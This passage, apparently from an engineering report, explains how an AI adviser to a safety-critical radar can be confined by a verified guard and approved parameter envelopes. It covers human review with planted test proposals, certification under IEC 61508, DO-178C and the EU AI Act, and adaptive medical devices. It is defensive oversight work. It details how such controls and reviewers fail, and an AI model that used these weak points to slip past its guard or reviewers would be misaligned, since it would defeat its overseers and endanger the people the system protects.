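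| Evidence | Place and date of each recording, and who chose it |
| Uncertainty | Based on 400 test targets, so the new Pd could be anywhere from 0.54 to 0.64 |
| Duration | Expiry time, and the set that the guard will restore |

The guard or another verified program should calculate the predicted effects, because the adviser could repeat its own mistake when predicting them. Without the line on false alarms, this proposal would appear to have no drawbacks.

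Reviewers also need a specific test to run. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study in which 36 people overseeing a coding agent missed hidden defects yet felt confident, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would expose a fault. A useful test of the wider window is to replay a recording from the shoreline. The reviewer, not the adviser, should choose that recording. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026), a protocol for checking AI judgement in science, recommends recalculating quantities from their inputs, which for Pd takes one line of arithmetic.

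### How many proposals fit in a shift

Review times vary widely with the task. Festor and colleagues planned about seven minutes per patient. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that the mammogram readers took 25 to 34 seconds per case. A radar engineer who forms an independent view, replays a recording and checks the result might need 20 minutes.

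Reviewers also need rest. European rules normally limit airport screeners to 20 minutes of continuous X-ray images, followed by at least ten minutes without any, according to CASRA (2018), a Swiss research centre for aviation security. *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* notes that little is known about how performance changes over time, so the limit is only a rough guide for other work. Applying the limit to the radar would allow one review every half hour, or 14 in seven working hours. An adviser that makes 50 proposals a day would then need four reviewers. Even if each review took seven minutes, one person could handle only 28 a day.

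*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns that reviewers who must approve every proposal start rubber-stamping them when there are too many, and recommends reserving case-by-case approval for high-stakes decisions. Time pressure can also make errors worse without making them more common. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples with AI help. In about 7% of all assessments, they replaced a correct estimate with a wrong one from the AI. This rate was about the same with or without time pressure, but their estimates were further from the truth when they had to hurry.

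To avoid overloading reviewers, the guard can accept at most 14 of the adviser's proposals per reviewer per shift and discard any whose predicted benefit is too small to matter. Engineers should then check whether reviewers catch fewer errors late in the shift and lower the limit if they do.

### Acceptance rates and test proposals

A high acceptance rate alone does not show whether the advice is good or the review careless. Suppose 1% of the adviser's proposals are unsafe. One reviewer approves every safe proposal and 5% of the unsafe ones. Another approves 99% of all proposals without reading them. Both accept about 99% of proposals, but the second approves about 20 times as many unsafe ones.

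Engineers can tell a careful reviewer from a careless one by mixing test proposals they know to be unsafe in with the real ones. Of 30 test proposals, the careful reviewer would reject 28 or 29, and the careless one would probably reject none.

A low acceptance rate doesn't prove careful review either. Given 1,000 proposals, ten of them unsafe, radar reviewers who performed like the physicians in Festor and colleagues' study would reject about 287 safe proposals and eight unsafe ones. The test set needs safe proposals as well as unsafe ones. *Known Good, Known Bad* suggests keeping a verified version of each item and making a second version with a single known error; a reviewer who rejects both has not found the error.

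Airports have long used this method. Their X-ray machines insert images of weapons into pictures of real bags and record whether the screener notices. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1.2 million such tests on 728 screeners at one European airport. Screeners who found more of the inserted images also found more of the real prohibited items carried by undercover testers. But they found a smaller share of the real items than of the inserted images, so the scores overstate real performance.

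A meaningful score takes many tests. The airport needed between 93 and 189 per screener in each half-year to separate good screeners from poor ones with the minimum reliability that psychologists recommend. It needed more if the result would affect someone's job. The number of tests needed rose as the average score approached 90%, partly because the easiest images no longer helped tell screeners apart. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing those images first.

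A radar team makes far fewer decisions. If one proposal in ten is a test, a reviewer who handles 14 proposals per shift needs about 21 shifts to complete the 29 tests mentioned earlier, and about 71 to complete 100. Engineers should therefore pool the whole team's results and run a larger set of tests on a test radar before the adviser enters service.

The choice of test proposals affects what reviewers learn to look for. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had students search for rare letters on a screen. Extra searches with a known target helped them find the real targets, but mainly those that resembled the known ones. Feedback after each extra search improved accuracy further. If a radar team's test proposals all set the threshold too high, reviewers could get better at catching high thresholds but not at catching a window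 that is too wide for a shoreline. Test proposals should use plausible values inside the envelope, as in a threshold increase for rain that has already stopped.

The guard must recognise test proposals and refuse to apply them even if a reviewer approves. The software should reveal each test immediately after the reviewer's decision. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners may assume a bag is safe once the machine shows that it contains no inserted image. To avoid this on the radar, the software should display a message only after tests, not after real proposals. The adviser should not learn from the tests.

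For every proposal, the log should record the reviewer's first judgement, the final decision, the reason and the time taken. A run of approvals that each took under a minute is a warning sign, even if no test has failed yet. The measurements also need repeating because reviewers' habits change. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites research on Kentucky judges who adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and later drifted back to their earlier practice.

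### Whether explanations help

Part of the evidence for explanations comes from Pesapane's experiment. When the radiologists also saw a heatmap of the areas that had influenced the AI, they followed wrong ratings in 18% of cases instead of 36%. The least experienced improved most, from 42% to 20%. However, the radiologists did the readings without heatmaps first, so practice may account for some of the improvement.

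Showing reviewers how reliable the advice is can also help. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), 72 physicians diagnosed six cases with AI advice that was wrong in three. Those who also saw the AI's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating for each case scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The rating was the average of three other language models' assessments, so it was closer to a second opinion than an explanation.

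Showing people an AI's written reasoning can make them more likely to follow wrong advice, as *AI Knows Best?* (2025) found for tutoring decisions. Highlighting the relevant text had no clear effect. Festor and colleagues tracked the eyes of 19 of their physicians, who looked more at the AI's screen when a recommendation was unsafe, but no more at its explanations. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a display of an AI agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but did not make them meaningfully more accurate.

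Explanations seem most promising when they point reviewers to evidence they can check, though the highlighting result shows that even this does not always work. A radar display could mark the cells that led to a proposal on a map, so that an engineer can see at once if they are all over open water. The display can withhold the adviser's written argument until the engineer has recorded a decision. The team can then use test proposals to check whether either feature improves its decisions.

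### Approving an envelope instead of each value

A controller like Gopal and Rouil's changes settings too fast for people to review each change, and a person who clicked to approve each one would in practice let the controller decide. Reviewers have to approve the envelope instead, because they have time to examine every setting it allows the controller to choose.

For the baseline radar, those settings are the eight combinations of window and Pfa in its envelope. In uniform noise, the baseline setting has a Pd of 0.52 at 15 dB, the lowest of the eight, so the adviser cannot make the radar miss more of these aircraft than it does now.

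At the shoreline, however, a window of 32 cells with a nominal Pfa of 10^-5 has an actual Pfa of about 1.6 × 10^-3, 160 times the permitted limit. An approver who saw only the figures for uniform noise would have no reason to object. The approval should therefore state the sectors and conditions it covers, and the guard should enforce them. The approval should also lapse on a fixed date, or earlier if anyone changes the receiver or the detector's software.

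The drawback of approving an envelope is that the operator can no longer apply local knowledge to each change. A switch that freezes the current settings gives back some of that control. Engineers should also review what the controller did, for example once a week. If it spent most of the week at one edge of the envelope, conditions may have moved beyond those the approvers considered.

Envelope approvals are too rare for the statistics used on individual proposals. An organisation that approves four envelopes a year would need more than seven years to collect 29 results. It can still test its approvers by adding one unsafe combination to a draft envelope, or by giving them old envelopes with known faults.

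## Certifying the separation

Before a safety-critical system enters service, its makers usually have to convince a certifier that it is safe. The certifier is normally a government authority in aviation and often an independent assessor in industrial plants. For the baseline radar, the certifier has to accept that the adviser cannot affect detection except through the guard, that every parameter set the guard permits is safe, and that the guard, monitor and fallback are as dependable as the function they protect.

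### A safety argument for the radar

Engineers often set out such claims in a safety case, which supports each claim with evidence and reasoning. Safety standards traditionally give each safety function a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4, with 4 the most demanding, and list measures for each level. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) argues that such lists hardly work for machine learning, and recommends that AI developers instead use a safety case to show why the measures they chose are sufficient for their particular system.

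The argument for the baseline radar is short. Suppose its hazard analysis has assigned SIL 2 to aircraft detection.

| Claim | Evidence | How to try to disprove it |
|---|---|---|
| The adviser can affect detection only through proposals that the guard accepts | Memory map, wiring diagram, list of every instruction that writes to the parameters | Stop the guard and try every other way to change a parameter; overload the shared hardware and check that the detector still finishes each turn |
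| Every parameter set is safe wherever the guard permits it | Formulas for uniform noise; recordings of shorelines, rain and neighbouring aircraft | Test the sets on recordings chosen by someone who did not help to set the limits |
| The guard, monitor and fallback each meet SIL 2 | Requirements, design reviews, code analysis, failure analysis, test results | Load an unsafe set, weaken the echoes or stop the test targets, and time the return to a working fallback |

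If only the guard can change the parameters, and it permits only safe sets, the radar stays safe however bad the adviser's proposals are. The SIL 2 claim is necessary because the guard could contain an error and conditions could change in ways the envelope does not cover.

A certifier may have little time to examine all this. In the process industry, one or two assessors typically prepare for a few days, spend a day or two on site, and check samples from the main documents, according to Lundteigen's *Functional Safety and IEC 61508*, a Norwegian university course text. A one-page argument that points to the evidence helps assessors choose what to sample.

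The claim about the envelope must cover changes between sets as well as each set alone. This is easy to show in uniform noise, because the baseline radar's detector keeps no data from one turn to the next. Of the eight combinations in the envelope, the baseline setting misses an aircraft at 20 dB most often, on 19.4% of turns. The chance of three successive misses is therefore at most 0.194³, or about 0.7%, whatever sequence of settings the adviser chooses. This is within the 1% requirement. The calculation again assumes that the echo varies independently from turn to turn. A detector that averages the noise over earlier looks would need a separate analysis.

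Some permissions depend on location, so a guard that allows a window of 32 cells only over open water needs a map of the coast. An error in that map could let the guard accept 32 cells at the shoreline, where the false-alarm probability (Pfa) can reach 1.6 × 10^-3, so the map needs checking as thoroughly as the guard's code. The safety case should also list the assumptions behind the formulas, such as exponential noise and the weakest echo the radar has to detect, and name someone responsible for noticing if any of them stops being true.

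Testing alone cannot establish SIL 2. For a function in continuous use, SIL 2 means less than one dangerous failure per million hours. To show this with 95% confidence, engineers would have to run the radar for three million hours, or about 340 years, without such a failure. Certifiers therefore rely heavily on evidence of how developers specified, built and checked the software.

Experience in service gives only limited support for certification. The first edition of Part 7 of IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, accepts field experience as one measure against faults if it covers at least ten systems in different applications, 100,000 operating hours and a year of service (International Electrotechnical Commission, 2000). Even with no failures, 100,000 hours would show only that the failure rate is below about 30 per million hours, which is 30 times the SIL 2 limit.

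IEC also points out that time in service is not evidence that a self-test routine works if no fault has occurred for it to detect. Likewise, a guard that has received only sensible proposals for ten years has no record of rejecting dangerous ones, so engineers have to test it with proposals they know to be unsafe.

### What IEC 61508 says about AI

Part 3 of IEC 61508 covers software, and many people believe that it rules out AI. Sovrano and Masetti (2022), in *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act*, cite the fifth row of Table A.2 in Part 3 as evidence that AI is not recommended at SIL 2 or above. They conclude that the standard practically forbids AI in much critical infrastructure. Lundteigen writes that the current (2010) edition does not permit AI.

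The row covers only "artificial intelligence – fault correction", a technique that IEC describes in Part 7. An AI system predicts and corrects faults while the equipment runs, using rules that developers might derive directly from the specification. Part 7 cites works from 1986 and 1989, including a textbook on expert systems, which follow written rules. *AI at work* (2021) also describes the row as covering error correction, and notes that at SIL 1 the standard neither recommends the technique nor advises against it. At higher levels the technique is "not recommended", but developers can still use it if they justify it to the assessor.

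*Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) accepts that the row concerns fault correction, but suggests that repeated training also counts as "dynamic reconfiguration", another technique in the same table. That reading seems too broad, because IEC uses the term for moving a system's functions onto the hardware that still works after a failure, which is quite different from retraining a model.

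The fault-correction row can still apply to a radar adviser, because changing the threshold to compensate for a failing amplifier arguably corrects a fault, although raising it in rain does not. The guard can avoid this by sending suspected equipment faults to a technician and rejecting any new setting proposed as the remedy.

Reading the row correctly does not make it much easier to put a neural network inside a SIL 2 function. IEC 61508 also expects developers to show that software matches its specification, behaves predictably and can be thoroughly verified. Lundteigen explains that this is difficult for AI because the training data give only an implicit specification, and nobody can review a trained network as they would ordinary code. The National Academies note that such a specification is always incomplete, because developers cannot collect data for every input.

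For a separated adviser, the rule on mixed software matters more than Table A.2. The 61508 Association's *CASS TOEs for Software Assessment in Relation to IEC 61508-3:2010 (Edition 2)* (2023), a guide for assessors and developers, explains that developers must treat all the software in a system as safety-related if any of it is, unless they can show adequate independence. If functions have different SILs, the highest applies to all of them, with the same exception. Without evidence of independence, the radar's adviser would therefore have to meet SIL 2.

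The guide calls for separation of memory, processor time, inputs and outputs, and the operating system's data. Developers must show either complete independence or control over any violation of it. Cores that share a chip's memory connection are not completely independent, but the overload test described earlier can show that this violation is under control.

### When a new setting counts as a modification

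Safety engineers normally treat a new setting as a change to the system. Lundteigen gives the example of a changed setpoint, which may require engineers to revise the hazard and risk assessment. They could not follow that procedure if an adviser changed settings 50 times a day.

The 61508 Association's guide lists "setting and adjustment" among a system's modes of operation, so a developer can argue that choosing an already assessed combination of parameter values from an approved envelope is normal operation rather than a modification. This argument works only if the original assessment covered every combination in the envelope, which is another reason to keep the envelope small. Widening the envelope, adding a parameter or changing the guard would still be a modification.

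Assessors cannot rely on the guide to prompt this check. Its entry for systems that users configure with data contains no assessment requirements and suggests that training and competence may be enough. An assessor who followed only that entry would have no reason to ask whether a window of 8 cells is safe with a multiplier of 21.9.

The adviser that only reports to an engineer resembles a development tool. IEC 61508 divides tools used away from the running system into three classes.

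| Tool class | Effect of an error in the tool | Radar example |
|---|---|---|
| T1 | Cannot contribute anything to the safety-related program or its data | Text editor for writing requirements |
| T2 | Can hide a defect but not create one | AI that selects test recordings |
| T3 | Can put an error into the program or its data | AI that recommends parameter values |

According to the 61508 Association, developers need evidence that a T3 tool conforms to its specification or documentation, and they must qualify each new version. Few developers could provide that evidence for a neural network. If they can't, the standard requires effective measures to control the effects of the tool's errors, and the guide lists checking the output as one possible measure. The standard's tool classes cover only tools that cannot directly influence the system while it runs, so none of them fits an adviser connected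 to the live radar.

The assessors must also be sufficiently independent. At SIL 2, the standard calls for an independent person or an independent department. It favours the department if the design or technology is new, which would usually be true of a radar with an AI adviser.

### The next edition and TS 22440

Sovrano and Masetti expected the standard to change by 2024, but the final vote on the third edition closed on 13 November 2026, according to a catalogue entry for IEC (2026). The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* page gives early 2027 as the expected publication date.

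The new edition's draft scope, reproduced in BSI's *BS EN IEC 61508-1 ED3*, explicitly covers AI. It includes Class I technology, in the ISO/IEC scheme described earlier, and Class II if developers meet the additional requirements in ISO/IEC TS 22440. It excludes Class III, although SILs can still apply to the hardware that runs it. TS 22440, the successor to TR 5469, is not yet complete. Comments on a committee draft of Part 3, which contains worked examples, closed on 11 April 2026.

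Separation makes the radar's certification less dependent on these documents. The guard, monitor and fallback are conventional software, which the current edition already covers. If developers prove that the adviser is independent of the safety function, the adviser's technology class should not affect the function's SIL.

The changes to Part 3 may also help developers make that argument. The draft (IEC, 2025) has an annex on preventing software elements on one computer from interfering with each other, in memory or in time. Another annex covers systems configured by data, including those with fixed functions whose users only choose settings, such as the radar's window and Pfa. According to IEC (2026), the final version also adds requirements for regression testing (repeating earlier tests after a change) and an annex on offline tools.

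### Parameters in DO-178C and ISO 26262

Aviation and car standards have long had rules for values that change what software does without changing its code. DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, does not ban AI at high safety levels, although Sovrano and Masetti list it among the standards that do. Neural networks are difficult to certify under it because developers must trace requirements through the design to the code and test them, and a network's weights do not correspond to individual requirements.

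DO-278A, the companion standard to DO-178C, covers ground systems such as the baseline radar. Its rules are very similar, but its term for these values is adaptation data. Three topics in DO-178C are directly relevant to the separation.

| Topic | What DO-178C requires | Counterpart in the radar |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter data items | The same software level as the program that uses them; correct values that are consistent with one another | The permitted parameter sets |
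| User-modifiable software | Changes only within limits approved beforehand, and only by the approved means | Proposals that pass through the guard |
| Partitioning | No interference through memory, inputs and outputs, or processor time | The kernel that separates adviser and detector |

A parameter data item is a file, such as a configuration table, that developers manage separately from the program. They can also verify it separately if they have shown that the program handles every file with the permitted structure and values. For the radar, they would test the detector with all eight permitted combinations and check that it rejects malformed files. The parameters get the same assurance level as the detector, so a team must verify even a single threshold to that level.

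The rule on user-modifiable software is the closest existing model for the guard. It was written for human users, such as airline staff who adapt a display to their company's procedures. Once a certifier has approved the limits, users can make changes within them without further approval. Software that enforces those limits must be assured to the same level as the software it protects, and the applicant must show that there is no other way to make a change. The rule also makes users responsible for their changes. An applicant could argue that an AI adviser counts as a user, but the organisation operating the radar would have to take responsibility for the adviser's changes because the adviser cannot.

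Under DO-178C, partitioning software must have at least the same level as the most critical program it separates. If the detector is at Level B, the second highest of the five levels, the partitioning kernel must be at Level B or A, even if the adviser is at Level D.

Part 6 of ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, covers calibration data, which are values that engineers apply after building the software, such as an engine's idle speed or a car radar's detection threshold. The data must not contain executable code, and developers must specify the valid values, the units and any known dependencies between values. A car radar's maker would have to record, for example, that a window of 8 cells needs a larger multiplier than one of 16. The standard suggests plausibility checks, duplicate storage and error-detecting codes to detect unintended changes.

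These protections assume that engineers choose the values during development. An adviser that selects among released sets while the car is moving does more than supply calibration data. The logic that accepts its choice is part of the vehicle's software and must meet the safety level of the function it affects.

### Rules for machine learning in aviation

None of these standards explains how to assure a trained model. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) describes this gap in aviation, where regulators limit how often a dangerous failure may occur, but developers apply those limits only to hardware. Software instead gets a development assurance level, which determines how rigorously they must develop it. Pai expects machine-learning components to need both failure limits and assurance levels, because they can fail to generalise even when developers follow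 the process correctly.

Pai noted in 2025 that the industry's own guidelines were still in preparation. The main one is ARP6983/ED-324, which SAE and its European counterpart EUROCAE are writing together. Regulators have so far published mostly proposals and plans.

| Document | Content | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EASA's NPA 2025-07 | General standards for AI that assists people or works with them | Published November 2025; comments closed in March 2026 |
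| Proposed Issue 03 of EASA's AI concept paper | Adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and Level 3 systems | Published June 2026; comments closed on 12 August |
| US Federal Aviation Administration's AI safety roadmap | Principles and plans for assuring AI | Published in 2024; not a means of compliance |

In September 2026, AVweb reported that EASA had not yet responded to the comments on NPA 2025-07. A second proposal will apply the general standards to particular areas of aviation. Proposed Issue 03 is the last concept paper planned under EASA's current AI roadmap, and EASA expects to consolidate its guidance next.

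The American roadmap distinguishes AI that has finished learning from AI that keeps learning in service, and favours introducing AI gradually, starting with lower-risk uses. The radar's adviser should therefore be easier to approve if its developers freeze each version, although the safety argument doesn't depend on freezing.

Because so much is unsettled, applicants should talk to the authority early. EASA recommends that authorities ask about the intended function, operating limits, human role, data sources, validation evidence and monitoring before they discuss how to approve a system. It also recommends early, non-binding technical discussions to avoid late surprises. For the radar, the one-page argument would be a good starting point. The most useful thing to learn is whether the authority accepts that the guard and envelope remove the need to verify the adviser.

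### Tools whose output someone verifies

EASA's exemption for AI tools supports that approach when an approved organisation fully and independently verifies the tool's output. Such a tool may not need qualification, meaning formal evidence that it can be trusted. If the organisation relies on the output in a safety-related activity without such verification, the tool needs qualification at a level that matches the risk. This extends an old principle in DO-178C, which requires qualification only when a tool replaces or reduces a required activity and nobody verifies its output.

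The radar adviser that reports to an engineer could qualify for this exemption, but only if each parameter set it proposes is fully and independently verified. Full verification means checking each set against every requirement in all the conditions where it will apply. Checking only a sample of proposals, or only their effect on false alarms, is not enough. Independent verification means using formulas and recordings that the adviser did not supply.

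If the team checks only the sectors that the adviser flags, nobody verifies that it was right not to flag the others. To keep the exemption, the engineer would have to continue the scheduled checks recommended earlier, which would remove some of the saving expected from the tool.

EASA limits the principle to tools that approved organisations use. An adviser that sends values to an operating radar is part of a system in service, so its developers cannot rely on the exemption. They can still use the same reasoning in the safety case, with the guard as the independent verifier.

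### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, including risk management, documentation and human oversight. One way for a system to qualify as high-risk is to be a safety component of a product that is covered by the EU laws listed in the Act's Annex I and needs a third-party conformity assessment. Article 3(14) of the 2024 text defines a safety component as one that fulfils a safety function, or whose failure or malfunction endangers people or property.

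In 2026 the European Commission published draft guidelines on the classification, which the legal news service Mondaq summarised. Under the draft, this definition is independent of those in other product laws, so a manufacturer cannot avoid it by showing that another law defines safety components more narrowly. The intended purpose determines the classification before the product goes on sale, so leaving an adviser switched off at first would not change its classification.

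Human involvement does not change the classification either, because it does not alter what the system is for. The Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so a manufacturer cannot avoid that category just by having its adviser send each proposal to an operator. Under *MIL-STD-882E*, by contrast, an operator's approval can place software in a less demanding category.

Under the guidelines, manufacturers also cannot avoid the rules by dividing a system into parts. If several AI systems together serve a high-risk purpose, regulators assess them as one system. For example, a manufacturer could not use one model to identify rain and another to recommend a threshold, then claim that the rain model merely describes the weather.

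A conventional guard differs from both of these because it can change what happens when the AI fails. If the adviser can set any value, its failure clearly endangers people. If a verified guard blocks every unsafe value, the manufacturer can argue that the adviser's failure endangers no one, so the adviser is not a safety component. But the definition does not specify whether to take other safeguards into account, and a regulator might consider what would happen if the guard failed too. Until the guidelines are final, it is safer to plan for high-risk status.

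The manufacturer has some time to prepare because an agreement in principle on 7 May 2026 postponed the main duties. According to Mondaq, the draft guidelines confirm the new dates.

| High-risk group | Original date | Deferred date |
|---|---|---|
| AI in sensitive areas listed in Annex III, including critical infrastructure | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products covered by the laws in Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

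Mondaq gives 2 August 2026 as the original date for both groups, but Article 113 of the Act set a 2027 date for Annex I products. Manufacturers should confirm the deferred dates in the EU's Official Journal before planning around them, because an agreement in principle does not amend the law.

The Act applies to aviation largely through sector rules. Article 108 amends the EU's basic aviation regulation so that future rules on AI safety components take account of the high-risk requirements. NPA 2025-07 is EASA's first response. A radar manufacturer will therefore probably face these requirements as aviation rules. Medical device makers, discussed in the next section, have their own rules.

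### Whether separation reduces the work

An example from Pai shows how much work separation can save. A camera and neural network on an aircraft detect no-entry signs at airports and warn the crew. The pilots remain the main safeguard, so the safety assessment rates a missing warning as a minor failure. Even so, the network's probability of failing to detect signs must be no more than 2 × 10^-4 per flight. Showing this directly, with 95% confidence, would take about 15,000 flights without such a failure, and all of them might have to be repeated after the network is retrained.

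The radar's adviser has no comparable target, because the safety argument holds for every proposal it could make. Engineers can retrain the adviser each month without revisiting the argument, as long as the guard, the envelope and the connection between adviser and guard stay the same. This advantage shrinks if the guard relies on a statistical test, which unsafe values can pass by chance.

The earlier objection that runtime assurance only shifts the burden of proof applies here too, and verifying the envelope can become the largest task. Testing the radar's 15 combinations of settings on six kinds of terrain takes 90 cases. Adding three more parameters with ten values each would raise that to 90,000. A formula can cover many cases at once, but without one, engineers may have to limit the adviser to a short list of tested combinations.

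For the baseline radar, separation probably reduces the total work, because the guard only does arithmetic, and the envelope is small and based on formulas.

The saving disappears if safety depends on the adviser choosing well. Suppose a different radar needs 16 cells at the shoreline and 32 over open water to meet its requirements, but its guard permits both values everywhere. The guard will then accept 32 cells at the shoreline or 16 over open water, although both are unsafe. The adviser therefore performs part of the safety function and must itself meet SIL 2. A certifier can test for this by having engineers replace the adviser with a program that picks permitted parameter sets at random. If the radar no longer meets its requirements, the separation has failed, even if every wire and memory boundary is correct.

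Such dependence can also develop after certification. Over open water, the best setting in the baseline radar's envelope detects an aircraft at 15 dB on 66% of turns and misses it three times in a row in 4% of cases. The baseline setting detects it on 52% of turns and misses it three times in a row in 11% of cases. If an airport came to expect the better performance and let controllers space aircraft more closely, a return to the baseline setting would nearly triple the chance of losing track of such an aircraft. The guard would accept the change because the baseline setting is also inside the envelope. The operator should plan only on the performance that the envelope guarantees, and ask for a new assessment before relying on anything better.

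## Medical devices that adjust their own settings

Some medical devices change their own settings while treating a patient. For others, software recommends settings to a clinician. An adaptive brain stimulator for Parkinson's disease varies its output within limits that a clinician sets. Fitting software for cochlear implants, which give deaf people some hearing by stimulating the auditory nerve, recommends settings to an audiologist. An implanted defibrillator automatically determines when to shock the heart, but a doctor chooses its main detection settings.

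| | Adaptive brain stimulator | Cochlear-implant software | Defibrillator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the limits | A clinician, for each patient | The audiologist | The manufacturer, by offering certain values |
| Who may change a value | The device, within those limits | The audiologist | The doctor; the device also adjusts its sensitivity from beat to beat |
| What the system records | Ten-minute averages, for up to 60 days | Hearing-test results, current and recommended settings | Fast heart rhythms, as far as memory allows |
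| If adaptation fails | The patient can return to constant stimulation | The implant keeps its existing settings | Some models have a backup detector |

### Adaptive brain stimulation

Deep brain stimulation sends electrical pulses through implanted electrodes to relieve the slowness, stiffness and tremor of Parkinson's disease. The stimulation is normally constant, but symptoms vary as each dose of medication takes effect and wears off. *Sensing data and methodology from the Adaptive DBS Algorithm for Personalized Therapy* (Stanslaski, Summers et al., 2024) describes a Medtronic implant that responds to these changes. The implant uses the same electrodes to measure a brain rhythm between 8 and 30 Hz, which tends to be strong when medication has worn off and weak when it is working.

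The implant has two adaptive modes. The fast mode uses a single threshold, raising stimulation to the upper limit within 250 milliseconds when the rhythm is above it and reducing stimulation to the lower limit when the rhythm is below. The slow mode uses two thresholds. Stimulation rises gradually when the rhythm is above the upper threshold, falls gradually when it is below the lower one, and stays constant in between. The default ramp times are two and a half minutes upwards and five minutes downwards.

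This is classical adaptation without machine learning, because the rule is fixed and a clinician sets its limits and thresholds for each patient. The upper limit is the strongest stimulation that controls symptoms with minimal side effects while the patient is off medication. The lower limit is the weakest stimulation that still controls symptoms when the medication is working. These limits form a small approved envelope for that patient.

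The limits reduce the harm a bad signal can do but do not eliminate it. Movement and heartbeats can contaminate the recording, which the implant counters with averaging and short delays. If contamination still made the rhythm look strong, stimulation would stay at the upper limit, which could cause involuntary movements at the peak of a dose. If the rhythm looked too weak, stimulation at the lower limit might not control symptoms once the dose wore off. A patient who notices either problem can pause the adaptation, which restores the earlier constant settings.

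The ten-minute averages let a clinician see whether the implant spends most of the day near one limit. They are too coarse to show individual changes in the fast mode, which can happen hundreds of times in ten minutes. Patients can also trigger a 30-second recording when they notice symptoms.

The main trial, ADAPT-PD, enrolled 68 people in the US, Canada and Europe who were already stable on constant stimulation. According to Cleveland Clinic, one of the trial sites, 45 of them were evaluated in at least one adaptive mode. Clinicians first spent up to two months adjusting the settings. Participants who tolerated both modes then used each for 30 days without knowing which was which, and could continue with their preferred mode for another ten months.

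*Long-Term Personalized Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson Disease* (2025) reports that 91% of the 40 people evaluated in the slow mode met the performance goal, as did 79% of the 35 in the fast mode. To meet it, a person's daily time with good symptom control and no troublesome involuntary movements had to fall by less than two hours compared with constant stimulation. All but one of the adverse effects related to stimulation resolved during setup and adjustment, and the device caused no serious adverse effects through the long-term follow-up.

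These results are encouraging for patients like those in the trial, but the researchers chose the two-hour limit afterwards, and participants knew that their stimulation was adaptive. People without a usable brain signal, or who tolerated neither mode, had already left the trial. The fast mode used 15% less energy than constant stimulation, whereas earlier short studies had suggested savings of 48% to 74%. Some of those studies let stimulation fall to zero, and in at least one of them symptoms occasionally returned. The lower limit in ADAPT-PD keeps stimulation from falling to zero, but perhaps reduces the energy saving. The technology was available to patients in the US by February 2025 (AJMC, 2025).

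### Recommended settings for cochlear implants

A cochlear implant's settings, which audiologists call a map, determine how strongly each electrode stimulates the nerve for quiet and loud sounds. An AI program called FOX uses a patient's hearing-test results and current map to predict how alternative maps would perform, then recommends the best. In *Setting and Reaching Targets with Computer-Assisted Cochlear Implant Fitting* (Vaerenberg, De Ceulaer and colleagues, 2014), 14 centres used FOX with 255 adults and children. The centres measured 66 aspects of each patient's hearing against preset targets, so a reviewer could check a new map by repeating the tests.

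The review *Prediction of Auditory Performance in Cochlear Implants Using Machine Learning Methods* describes a comparison of FOX with manual programming in 47 experienced implant users. With FOX, they could hear sounds at 6,000 Hz that were 10 dB quieter, and they did 10% better on discrimination tests. Of these users, 89% chose FOX. These figures suggest FOX's advice is good on average, but they do not show how often it recommends a map that an audiologist should reject.

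*Tele-Audiology* describes another experiment, in which six adults tested their own hearing and received a recommended map from FOX. Four completed every test without help, and all six felt comfortable with the process. An audiologist still had to review each map, so the software had no formal authority, although automation bias could give it authority in practice.

*ARTFit* (Gärtner, Bräcker and colleagues, 2022) tested a tool that leaves the audiologist more to do. The tool measures how the auditory nerve responds to the implant and drafts an initial map, which the audiologist switches on and adjusts until the loudness is comfortable. The audiologist cannot simply accept the draft because it is incomplete.

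Complaints from adult users are a further check on maps that make sounds too loud. Users are less likely to notice a map that makes some speech sounds too quiet, because they may not know what they are missing, and a small child may be unable to describe either problem. Repeating the hearing tests is therefore a better check than asking whether the user is satisfied. There is usually time to repeat them, since the implant can keep its old map until the audiologist approves a new one.

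### Defibrillator settings that treat less often

An implanted defibrillator treats dangerously fast rhythms in the heart's lower chambers. The most urgent is ventricular fibrillation, in which the chambers quiver instead of pumping and, without a shock, the patient usually dies within minutes. Ventricular tachycardia is more regular and may stop by itself. The device can treat it with a burst of rapid pacing pulses, which patients may not feel, or with a shock, which is painful. If the device misclassifies a harmless fast rhythm as dangerous, it may give either treatment needlessly.

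The MADIT-RIT trial tested whether making detection harder to trigger would help. It randomly assigned 1,500 patients to three sets of settings, according to the American College of Cardiology's *Multicenter Automatic Defibrillator Implantation Trial–Reduce Inappropriate Therapy* (2012).

| Settings | Heart rate at which treatment starts, and delay | Needless treatment | Needless shocks | Deaths |
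|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 170 beats per minute after 2.5 seconds; 200 after 1 second | 20% | 4% | 6.6% |
| High-rate | 200 after 2.5 seconds | 4% | 2% | 3.2% |
| Delayed | 170 after 60 seconds; 200 after 12 seconds; 250 after 2.5 seconds | 5% | 3% | 4.3% |

Both new sets of settings greatly reduced needless treatment, mostly by preventing needless pacing. Deaths were about half as common with the high-rate settings as with the conventional ones. Deaths also fell with the delayed settings, but that reduction could have been due to chance. Fainting, which might have revealed missed arrhythmias, was equally common in all three groups. Appropriate treatment fell too, from 22% of patients with the conventional settings to 9% with the high-rate settings and 6% with the delayed ones, probably because many of the slower arrhythmias stopped before the device intervened.

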